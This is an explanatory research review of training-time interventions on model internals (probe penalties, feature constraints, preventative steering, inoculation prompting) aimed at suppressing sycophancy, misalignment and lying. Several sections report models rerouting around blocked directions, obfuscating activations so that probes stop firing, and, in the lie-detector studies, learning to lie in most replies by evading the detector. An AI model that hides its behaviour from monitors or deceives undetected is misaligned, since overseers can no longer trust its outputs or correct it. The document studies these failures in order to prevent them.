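# Acting on a behaviour's internal pathway during training: when optimisation finds another route and when the pressure is absorbed

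## Internal directions and the ways training can act on them

Large language models learn in two broad stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example replies and on judgements about which of two replies is better. Post-training can also introduce unintended behaviour, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside networks, have found that they can often detect such a behaviour in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to reply, and can strengthen or weaken it by altering those numbers. Several groups have therefore tried to act on the activations during training to stop the model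 from learning the behaviour. In some of their experiments the model learns it anyway, by a route the intervention did not cover, while in others it mostly does not.

Preference data for fine-tuning an assistant consists of prompts, each with two replies and a label for the better one. For a prompt about the health benefits of regular exercise, one reply might simply answer, while the other opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and compliments the user on an insightful question. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of this kind to see which reply automated judges would pick. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic reply roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who labels data with such a judge therefore puts a reward for flattery into the training set.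 In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimisation amplifies agreement with false beliefs when agreeing replies are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones.

The pull towards validation is weaker with human labels. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three sets of human judgements and found only a modest preference for the more validating reply (10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points), often in cases where validation was the right response. The pull can also come from a small part of the data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, searched Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and found a cluster of physics prompts that trains a model to answer sycophantically.

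Suppose the developer has also found a direction in the model's activations whose strength rises when the model flatters. Training on the data rewards flattery, and the developer can use this direction to track flattery in the activations. The developer must then decide what to do with the direction during training.

### Directions, probes and latents

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers it carries a vector of activations h, usually thousands of numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (MLP) does further processing. Leaving out a normalisation step:

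h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so what layer 10 writes is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

To find a direction for flattery, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, took simple sums and factual questions, prepared answers with and without user-directed praise, and recorded h at the end of the sentence. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

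v = (mean of h over flattering replies) − (mean of h over plain replies)

Subtracting the average activation for plain replies from the average for flattering ones cancels whatever both groups share, such as the topic. If activations had only two components, and averaged (3, 1) over flattering replies and (1, 1) over plain ones, the difference v would be (2, 0). The dot product h·v then gives a flattery score for any new reply with activation h.

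Such a score is usually measured by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vennemeyer and colleagues extracted directions that reached values above 0.9, and praise was already separable by the eighth layer of one of their models. An AUROC only measures ranking on a particular set of examples, so it does not show that the model uses the direction to produce the behaviour.

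A linear probe computes something very similar,

z = w·h + b,

but here a fitting procedure such as logistic regression chooses the weights w and the offset b, so that z tends to come out positive on labelled examples of the behaviour and negative on the rest. The weight vector is itself a direction, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probe weights in just this way, first to locate sycophancy and then to alter it.

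Both methods need someone to name the behaviour in advance and collect examples of it, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction, and researchers work out what it stands for from the text that activates it. Even the smallest dictionary in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) has more than 60,000 latents. SAEs tend to split a broad concept into several narrow latents, so a developer who picks one "flattery" latent may have picked only part of flattery.

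Steering tests whether a direction controls the behaviour as well as tracking it. During a forward pass, with the weights untouched, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv

and looks at what the model writes. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along the praise direction, the rate of praise moved strongly and the rate of agreement hardly at all. Such clean control is not guaranteed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) is a negative result for the tendency to give way when a user pushes back, and it cites work by Genadi and colleagues in which sycophancy was readable from the residual stream, yet steering succeeded only in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

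### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt with a finished reply and adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. The model tends to pick up whatever the replies have in common.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. For a prompt with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻ it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

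where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how tightly the frozen copy restrains the trained one. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing in the formula separates a reply that won on substance from a reply that won on flattery.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the group averages 0.6, the update makes a reply with reward 0.9 more likely and a reply with reward 0.4 less likely.

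RL usually comes with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model π₀. The objective is to maximise expected reward minus β times that divergence, and its ideal solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept it favours. On this view, a reward that favours both helpfulness and flattery makes the model more likely to produce both. The decomposition assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, but in practice they often are not.

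Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of small matrices for each chosen one. The product of each pair is added to the original matrix. LoRA takes less memory and compute than full fine-tuning, and it limits the kinds of change that training can make.

Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour far beyond what the training data covers. Emergent misalignment, for example, is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers on a separate set of general prompts rose from 0 to 40 per cent. Much of the work on internal interventions uses this effect as a test case because it is easy to produce and because the bad advice and the general misconduct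 can be measured separately.

### Penalising, holding and supplying

A developer with a direction for flattery can put a price on it. In supervised fine-tuning this means adding the probe's output to the loss,

L_total = L_task + λ · p(h),

where p(h) is the probability of flattery according to the probe and λ sets the price. In RL the same idea means subtracting a multiple of the score from the reward. Either form is a probe penalty.

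The developer can instead hold the relevant features where they were in the starting model, with a feature constraint. In BLOCK-EM a frozen copy of the starting model processes the same text as the model in training. For each chosen latent k whose activation rises with misalignment, the loss includes

ReLU( z_k − z_k^base )²,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The term costs nothing while the latent stays at or below its original level, and the cost climbs steeply once fine-tuning pushes it higher. (For latents that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed.) A probe penalty keeps pressing on a score that was high from the start, whereas this constraint only resists growth. A close relative is concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues, which removes a concept's representation from the activations during training.

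The remaining option is to push the model towards flattery during training. In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors, the developer adds αv to the activations throughout fine-tuning, with α positive so that the model flatters more, and removes the vector afterwards. The reasoning is that the added vector already makes flattering replies probable, so the weights have less to learn from them. In this report, "absorption" refers to this effect. Inoculation prompting can have the same effect by using a prompt that asks for flattery during training and is removed when the model is used.

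### How much the optimiser learns about the probe

With probe penalties, it also matters how closely the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) comes into contact with the probe. There are four degrees of contact, and they expose the probe to very different pressure.

The lightest way to use a probe in training is to label data with it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the small model Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each prompt and scored them with a toxicity probe on layer 20. They then trained the model with ordinary DPO, using the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the highest-scoring reply as the rejected one. The labels were fixed before training, so later changes in the model's activations could not alter them. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) leave the language model's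 weights unchanged. They subtract a sycophancy score from a reward model's output and use the result to pick the best of up to 32 replies.

A probe can also score rewards during RL while reading a frozen model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. Their reward probes read the original model's activations as it processes text written by the model being trained. The trained model's internal representations therefore affect the score only through the text it writes. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probe, but anyone can inspect that text.

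The probe can also score the activations of the model being trained, with that score used in the RL reward. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) lists this as a separate option, in which no gradient passes through the probe. The optimiser receives one number per reply, so it can make well-scored replies more likely, but it has no information about which change to the activations would have lowered the score. The activations still shift as the weights change, so the score may fall because the representation has shifted, without a matching improvement in the text.

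The most direct method is to pass gradients through the probe. Wehner and Fritz did this too, in a separate supervised experiment with the penalty formula above and λ = 1. Back-propagation, which calculates the direction in which to change each weight, runs from the probe's output into the network, so every update uses precise local information about how to lower z. If the easiest way to do that is to rotate h slightly away from w, the optimiser will find it quickly.

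A probe can be frozen while the model trains, or updated, meaning that it is refitted as the model changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe takes a number of fitting steps on the model's new activations after each change to the model. A small rotation that defeats a frozen probe may gain little against an updated one.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a model is trained to lower a probe's score for flattery, the score can fall because the model flatters less, or because it still flatters but with obfuscated activations, which no longer trigger the probe.

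### The incentive that remains

Penalising a flattery score or holding a flattery latent in place does not change the labels. The flattering reply about exercise is still the preferred one, so making it more probable still lowers the task loss. Supplying the direction also leaves the labels unchanged, but it changes how much the weights must move to fit them.

Nanda similarly says that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If the only way to do well on the task is to break the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the data also permit an acceptable solution, the intervention only has to make the unwanted solution harder to learn than the acceptable one. A model can learn to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned, so a constraint on general misalignment leaves that training task achievable. However, a model can't fit a preference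 label that exists only because one reply flatters unless it learns to flatter.

The outcome also depends on how the behaviour arises inside the network. If every flattering reply depends on v at one layer, that layer is a bottleneck, and pressure there should reduce the behaviour. If other directions or later layers can produce the same words, training can reroute the behaviour through computations that the intervention does not cover. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for praise and agreement, which suggests that rerouting might require little change. If a developer suppresses the praise direction while the labels still reward validation of any kind, training can still strengthen the agreement direction.

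## A small worked model of blocking and supplying a direction

A model with two weights can produce both outcomes: a trait that returns by another route, and training pressure that is absorbed. Let s be the strength with which a network expresses a trait such as flattery, and let two routes feed it:

s = w₁ + 0.2·w₂

The weight w₁ is the known route, for which the developer has a direction. The weight w₂ is a weaker route that the developer has not found, and a unit of it yields only a fifth as much flattery. The training data push s towards 1 through the loss

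L = ½(1 − s)²

and both weights start at 0. The model is an illustration, not evidence. Its coefficients are arbitrary, and a language model has far more than two routes to anything. Its advantage is that a reader can check every result by hand.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. With very small steps, and with t standing for the step size times the number of steps,

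dw₁/dt = 1 − s and dw₂/dt = 0.2·(1 − s).

So w₂ is always a fifth of w₁. Training stops at s = 1, where w₁ + 0.2·(0.2·w₁) = 1.04·w₁ = 1, which gives w₁ ≈ 0.96 and w₂ ≈ 0.19. About 96 per cent of the trait runs through the known route. The weak route's coefficient affects both how fast w₂ grows and how much each unit of w₂ adds, so a route a fifth as strong contributes a twenty-fifth as much of the trait. A developer who inspected this network would find one flattery direction and might reasonably think it produced all of the trait. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses a related effect in neural networks, where strong features take up the gradient needed to learn weaker ones.

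### Blocking the known route

Suppose the developer holds w₁ at 0. Only w₂ can move, and

ds/dt = 0.2 × 0.2·(1 − s) = 0.04·(1 − s), so s = 1 − exp(−0.04t).

At t = 5 the trait is 0.18, where an unblocked network would have reached 0.99. At t = 50 it is 0.86, and it ends at 1 with w₂ = 5. The block made learning 26 times slower but didn't change the trait's final value.

The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the coefficient. If the second route had a coefficient of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the trait would take a hundred times longer to return. But weak routes add up, so twenty-five of them with a coefficient of 0.2 each would together bring the trait back about as fast as the known route could have built it.

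Adding a finite penalty ½λw₁² to the loss leads to the same final weights for any positive λ. Training can only settle where the gradient for each weight is zero. For w₂ that requires 0.2·(1 − s) = 0, so s = 1. For w₁ it requires 1 − s = λw₁, so w₁ = 0 and hence w₂ = 5. The size of λ affects only the path to these values. With λ = 1, w₁ first rises to about 0.47, then falls towards 0 as w₂ grows. The one-sided penalty in BLOCK-EM would behave identically here, since w₁ never falls below 0.

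Without a second route, the same penalty would hold the trait at s = 1/(1 + λ) permanently, which is 0.1 for λ = 9. A developer can't tell from the penalty or from early training whether the penalised route is the only one.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derived this regrowth in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, using a linear network that has to build its second route. An encoder turns the input, which contains several wanted features and one unwanted one, into a hidden vector. A fixed projection then deletes the direction carrying the unwanted feature, and a linear head reads the rest. The gradient never reaches the deleted direction, so the old encoding stays frozen. A new encoding starts to grow from the first step, along the direction the head already uses to read the wanted features. When trained to convergence, the network returns to its original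 reliance on the unwanted feature. With residual blocks, every block below the projection gets the same pressure to rebuild the unwanted feature's encoding.

Stopping early can help in their model if a wanted feature correlates with the unwanted one. The network then recovers most of its lost accuracy by relying more on the wanted feature, and shifts back to the unwanted one in a later phase that is slower by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 19, and between the phases reliance on the unwanted feature is about half its old level, while only about 5 per cent of the extra loss from the block remains. With no correlation, as in the two-weight model, stopping early doesn't help, because the loss can only fall if the network returns to the unwanted feature.

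### Adding an anchor

An anchor is a cost for moving weights away from their starting values. Keep w₁ at 0 and add ½·0.1·w₂². Training now stops where the pull of the data equals the pull of the anchor:

0.2·(1 − 0.2·w₂) = 0.1·w₂

This gives w₂ ≈ 1.43 and s ≈ 0.29, and further training does not raise s. More generally, with an anchor of strength μ on every free weight, s ends at G/(G + μ), where G is the sum of the squared coefficients of the free routes. With the same anchor, s would end at 0.91 if neither weight were blocked, or if the developer blocked w₁ but twenty-five weak routes remained. An anchor therefore protects well only when the block has removed most of the easy ways to produce the trait. But a useful skill that depended on an equally weak route would also stop at 0.29.

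A KL penalty acts on the model's outputs instead of its weights. Its nearest equivalent here is a penalty of ½κs², which holds the trait at 1/(1 + κ) whichever route produces it. Rerouting cannot avoid this penalty, but the penalty applies equally to any improvement that changes the outputs.

### Supplying the trait instead

Now leave both weights free, add a constant c to s throughout training, and remove it afterwards. The loss is

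L = ½(1 − c − w₁ − 0.2·w₂)²

and training stops when the weights supply what the constant does not, at w₁ + 0.2·w₂ = 1 − c. With c = 1 the loss is zero from the start and the weights learn nothing. With c = 0.6 they learn the remainder, and the trait stands at 0.4 once the constant is gone. The developer does not need to know about the second route, because the constant acts on s itself and so reduces the pressure on both routes equally.

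The developer needs to know how much of the trait is in the data. Suppose the data are clean, with a target of 0, and the developer still adds c = 1. The weights must cancel the constant, so removing it leaves the trait at −1, below where it started. A real trait score usually can't go below zero, so this effect would be visible only in a model that already showed some of the trait.

The idea is older than its use on language-model personalities. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) studied classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another, which they can often do from the second sentence alone. Its method trains one classifier on that shortcut, trains another to correct the first one's errors, and uses only the second at test time. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) similarly combines the predictions of a shortcut-only model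 and the main model during training, then evaluates the main model alone.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a linear theory of inoculation prompts that contains the constant-offset result as a special case:

learned change = k × (level in the training replies − level the prompt already elicits)

Here k is the share of the learned change that carries over from the training prompt to an ordinary one. In the two-weight model, k = 1. To test whether k is stable, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on replies written to show two traits at once, then scored eight traits under each of four combinations of data and prompt. The estimates of k were close to 1 and slightly lower for large changes. In one case the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training replies contained, and training lowered the trait, as the formula predicts.

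### A second thing to learn

Training data usually contain something worth learning as well. Let q be a useful skill with its own term in the loss, which the constant does not touch:

L = ½(1 − s − c)² + ½(1 − q)²

Then dq/dt = 1 − q, and q rises to 1 for every value of c, so the skill is learned in full while the trait is absorbed.

One assumption behind this result is that the constant supplies none of the skill. If it also supplies a fraction r of the skill for each unit of the trait, q ends at 1 − rc. Wichers and colleagues produced both situations. When the data were playful and brief, a model trained with a prompt asking for brevity learned almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the data were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, because playful replies tend to be empathetic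 anyway.

The other assumption is that the data reward the skill separately. If the loss depended only on the total, as in ½(1 − s − q − c)², then with c = 1 it would already be zero at s = q = 0, and training would increase neither s nor q. DPO is closer to this case than supervised fine-tuning is, because its loss depends on a single margin between two replies.

### Predictions, and some early comparisons

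Blocking and supplying follow different courses over time. The table gives the trait's strength in the two-weight model, with any constant removed before measuring.

| Intervention | t = 5 | t = 50 | t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty on w₁ with λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| w₁ held at 0 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| w₁ held at 0, anchor on w₂ | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Constant c = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

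At t = 5 the block looks better than the partial constant, but from about t = 13 it is worse. A comparison that stops after one short run could therefore rank the methods wrongly. The model predicts that a block that leaves other routes open will suppress the behaviour at first, but that the behaviour will later return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return when they trained for longer.

The delay should be long only if the remaining routes are weak, and in one experiment they do not seem to be. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on replies with an "evil" persona and deleted the part of the gradient along the persona's direction, at every layer and token. After one epoch the model's trait score was 89.6 out of 100, against 90.0 without the deletion. If w₂ stood for everything outside that direction, its coefficient would have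 to be far larger than 0.2.

The model predicts that anchors used alone have a modest benefit. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing methods across nine set-ups. One of them, a KL penalty on neutral prompts, did worst overall, even with its strength tuned for each set-up. This result fits the prediction, but only loosely, because the penalty constrains outputs on unrelated prompts rather than weights, as an anchor would.

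A partial constant should absorb the trait in proportion to its size. Grant and colleagues varied the strength of preventative steering and measured the persona after removing the vector. The score was 91.7 with no steering, 63.3 at strength 1, 44.5 at 1.5 and 33.3 at 2, so each unit of strength removed roughly 30 points. At strength 9 the score was 2.8. The two-weight model fits the loss less well. In that model, the constant that minimises the initial loss also leaves nothing to learn. The loss on Grant and colleagues' data was lowest at a strength of only 0.75, yet the trained model still learned most of the trait at strength 1. Beyond the minimum, the vector supplies more of the direction than the data contain and training counteracts it, as it does when c exceeds 1, but the trait evidently has parts that the vector does not supply.

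Prompts depart from the worked model in the other direction. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicit more of the behaviour usually protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth, with the base model Qwen-2-7B, none of the prompts elicited any cheating on coding tests, so c was effectively 0, but training with them still reduced cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Tan and colleagues with the same short title, describes the mechanism as narrowing the gap between the model's initial and expected expression of the trait, which is the constant-offset account. It adds that the model might learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present. In Wichers and colleagues' formula, that would mean a small k, which can protect a model even when the prompt elicits nothing.

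The model predicts a side effect when the data is clean. Chen and Arditi report one in *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), where sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero.

In the two-weight model, a second skill is learned in full, but this holds only approximately in real models. Chen and Arditi taught a model 1,000 new facts while steering it towards hallucination, at the strength that kept hallucination at its starting level. Accuracy on the facts reached 79 per cent, against 93 per cent without steering. Grant and colleagues found a larger loss when they wrote their "evil" training replies in capital letters. Steering at strength 2 cut the share of capitals in the model's own replies from 99.4 to 50.8 per cent. Steering can also affect behaviour that the two-weight model does not represent. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona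 Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering one Qwen model towards hallucination during fine-tuning cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, while hallucination stayed above 75 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

Both routes in the model are linear. Fel and colleagues found a nonlinear route in a small residual network with a nonlinear block on either side of the projection. They recomputed the deleted direction every 20 steps to track the unwanted feature. At first the network rebuilt a linear encoding between deletions. After 600 to 800 steps it was using the feature as well as before, and its accuracy immediately after a deletion was within 0.01 of the best possible. A linear probe could then recover little of the feature, but a nonlinear probe recovered nearly all of it, because the network had stored the feature multiplied by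 one of the wanted features. The sign of that product flips with the wanted feature, so the signal available to a linear probe averages to zero, but a later layer that also receives the wanted feature can undo the flip. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block above the projection, accuracy fell to chance.

The weight w₁ also keeps its meaning throughout training, whereas the meaning of a direction in a real network may change. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, activations moved across a frozen probe's boundary within the first five fine-tuning steps.

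Finally, the two-weight model has a fixed target, whereas in reinforcement learning a model can only learn from the replies it writes. Suppose a behaviour appears with probability p and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. A blocked behaviour might remain absent indefinitely because the model never produces replies that use the other route. Supplying the behaviour could backfire for the same reason, by making a very rare behaviour frequent enough for the reward to reinforce. Riché and colleagues list this among the known drawbacks of inoculation prompts, which can shift a model's exploration towards the strategies the developer wants to avoid.

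## Experiments where a probe selects or labels responses

The least direct way to use a probe is to score finished replies and use the scores to choose which reply to keep, or which of two to label as better.

### Choosing among finished replies

Papadatos and Freedman tried this on sycophancy in 2024. Their probe reads the activations of the reward model, the network that scores replies, and not those of the language model that writes them. For each reply t it gives a sycophancy score S(t), positive for sycophantic replies and negative for others. The surrogate reward is

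R̂(t) = R(t) − λ·S(t),

where R is the reward model's ordinary output.

They trained the probe on about 400 examples. When trained only on opinion questions, it scored any agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions with a correct answer and labelled agreement on these as sycophantic only when the user and the assistant were both wrong. The remaining examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems. The probe classified 94 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

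To set λ, they had the language model OpenChat-3.5 write 32 comments on each of a set of poems, then chose the value at which the standard deviation of λS was 0.75 times that of R, averaged over the poems. The original reward therefore still counted for more than the penalty. If R and S were uncorrelated and roughly normal, the best of 32 replies by R̂ would be about 1.7 standard deviations above average on R and 1.2 below average on sycophancy. The best by R alone would be about 2.1 above average on R and average on sycophancy. If the reward model favours flattery, R and S are correlated, and the reply chosen by R̂ would tend to score lower on R and higher on sycophancy than in the uncorrelated case.

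In the test, OpenChat-3.5 commented on each of 300 poems with no hint of the user's opinion, then after the user claimed to like it, and then after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged how often the comments on "liked" and "disliked" poems were more positive than the neutral ones. The difference between the two rates is the positivity gap, which is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that only repeats it. The assistant Starling-LM scored 70 per cent on "liked" poems and 7 per cent on "disliked" ones, a gap of 63 points.

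With UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, choosing by R alone widened the gap as the number of candidates N rose from 1 to 32, while choosing by R̂ narrowed it. With Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, R alone already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. Only the UltraRM result is therefore evidence that a probe can reverse a reward model's tendency to favour sycophancy.

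GPT-4 judged the comments, so the result doesn't depend on the probe's own scores. But the probe's training data included comments on other poems, where the non-sycophantic examples were neutral in tone. A probe that had partly learned to detect strong sentiment would favour bland comments, which would also narrow the gap.

Best-of-N selection is also a weak test of what training would do. It changes no weights in either network, so the computation that produces flattery can't be rerouted within the model. The search is also limited, because selecting from 32 samples can make a reply at most 32 times more likely. A reply that OpenChat-3.5 would write once in a million attempts would still appear at most once in about 31,000. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each round samples from the updated model. A rare form of flattery that gets a low score from the probe probably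 won't appear in 32 samples, but reinforcement learning may well find it over thousands of updates.

Later theory supports the form of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. They showed that ordinary training reaches this policy if the developer subtracts an agreement penalty from the reward, and they cite Papadatos and Freedman as empirical validation. Their penalty needs a reliable detector A(x, y) that depends only on the prompt and the reply. A frozen probe has this form, but the score of a probe on the model in training also depends on the current weights.

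### When no single reply looks sycophantic

Selection can only work if individual replies differ visibly in sycophancy, and in one realistic training pipeline they barely do. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the open model OLMo 3 7B. They asked it factual questions, pushed back on its correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. DPO raised this rate from 12 to 32 per cent. But they found only 11 examples in the preference data in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly give way in any of them.

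The cause seems to be which models wrote the replies. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives way under pushback 22.5 times as often. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, which apparently passes on the larger model's sycophancy even when the subject is unrelated. Training on this half of the data alone produced a rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's replies the preferred ones, the rate after DPO was 0.6 per cent.

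They then used a probe to find and remove the examples responsible. Removing up to 60,000 of them had only a weak effect, although the same method works for other behaviours. Fel and colleagues did the same with their own sycophancy probe and got a small reduction in sycophancy after removing 30,000 pairs. The tokens that activated the probe most strongly looked much like those that activated random directions. Adjusting the reward of each example did little better. Both methods reduced sycophancy only about as much as a lower learning rate would have for the same loss of learning.

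A penalty on how much the model's preference for one reply over the other depended on the sycophancy direction did work. It kept sycophancy near its level before DPO, and the model still gained nearly all of the intended capabilities. So the direction was relevant to what the model learned, even though it couldn't be used to identify the examples that taught it. It is unclear how to reconcile the diffuse signal with the cluster of physics prompts that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci, unless the two groups measured different kinds of sycophancy.

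### Labelling replies with a lie detector

The most detailed experiments on probe-labelled training concern lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) considered a developer with many cheap labellers, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and a few expensive ones, who can recognise it as a lie. A detector flags suspicious replies, and only those go to the expensive labellers.

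Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains several facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question that touches on at least one of them, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The detector is a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5 per cent of the dataset, with an AUROC of 0.993. Cundy and Gleave could vary its sensitivity, the share of lies it flags, by moving its threshold, but higher sensitivity also meant more false alarms.

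Simulated labellers gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth a reward of 1 and a detected lie a reward of −1. The chance that the truthful reply wins the label is

P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)),

so an undetected lie beats the truth 73 per cent of the time and a detected lie about 12 per cent of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5 per cent for the latter, but their rewards give 12.) The detector had no other part in the training.

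Unlike a penalty or a feature constraint, the probe here changes the labels and so removes part of the incentive to lie, as Wehner and Fritz's probe-labelled DPO does for toxicity. The model still has an incentive to tell the lies that the probe misses.

After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, one arm used DPO on the fixed pairs. The other trained a reward model on the same pairs and then used GRPO, with eight new replies to each prompt. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies were deceptive. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column follows from the reward formula.

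| Training | Detector sensitivity | Pairs in which the label favours the lie | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the model lied in 93 per cent of its replies. The truthful reply won in most pairs, so a model that lied without regard to the detector would have earned 0.29 per lie (0.57 × (−1) + 0.43 × 2), against 1 for the truth. Lying so often earns more than honesty only if most of the lies escape detection, and they did. The original model lied in 22 per cent of its replies before this training, so the other two rows are improvements.

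Across the GRPO runs, models shifted abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive as sensitivity fell. Deception exceeded 85 per cent in some runs once sensitivity was below a threshold, which Cundy and Gleave put at values from 60 to 75 per cent in different passages. DPO models became more deceptive only gradually, and their deception rate stayed under 25 per cent at realistic sensitivities.

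Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples new replies, so it can reinforce lies that go undetected, whereas DPO trains on one fixed pair per prompt and mostly learns how often lies are preferred overall. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate exploration, because GRPO also optimises against a learned reward model, whose quality affects the result. When they trained the reward model on the true rewards, the GRPO policies became honest only above a sensitivity of about 75 per cent, instead of about 60.

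The KL penalty mattered most when the detector's sensitivity was only around 70 per cent. A weak penalty (β below 0.05) then led to undetected lies in about 90 per cent of replies, while deception fell towards zero as β rose. At around 90 per cent sensitivity, β made much less difference, and in the DPO runs it made no clear difference. This agrees with the two-weight model, where a penalty on outputs restrains a trait whichever route produces it. But if the reference model lies, the penalty pulls the trained model towards lying.

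Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the reinforcement learning arm to models with up to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty so that every model moved about equally far from its reference. At a sensitivity of 99 per cent, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34 per cent in the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent in the largest, which had only a single run. Larger reward models were no worse at identifying which lies earned a reward. The improvement seems to be partly because the larger reference models lied less to begin with.

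They also found that Cundy and Gleave's judge had been too lenient, mainly because it often accepted misleading omissions as truthful. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained at 70 per cent sensitivity, the old judging prompt classed 57.5 per cent of replies as deceptive and a stricter one classed 74 per cent. A human annotator agreed with the stricter prompt in 28 of the 33 disputed cases. The low deception rates in the earlier experiment, including those for DPO, may therefore be somewhat underestimated.

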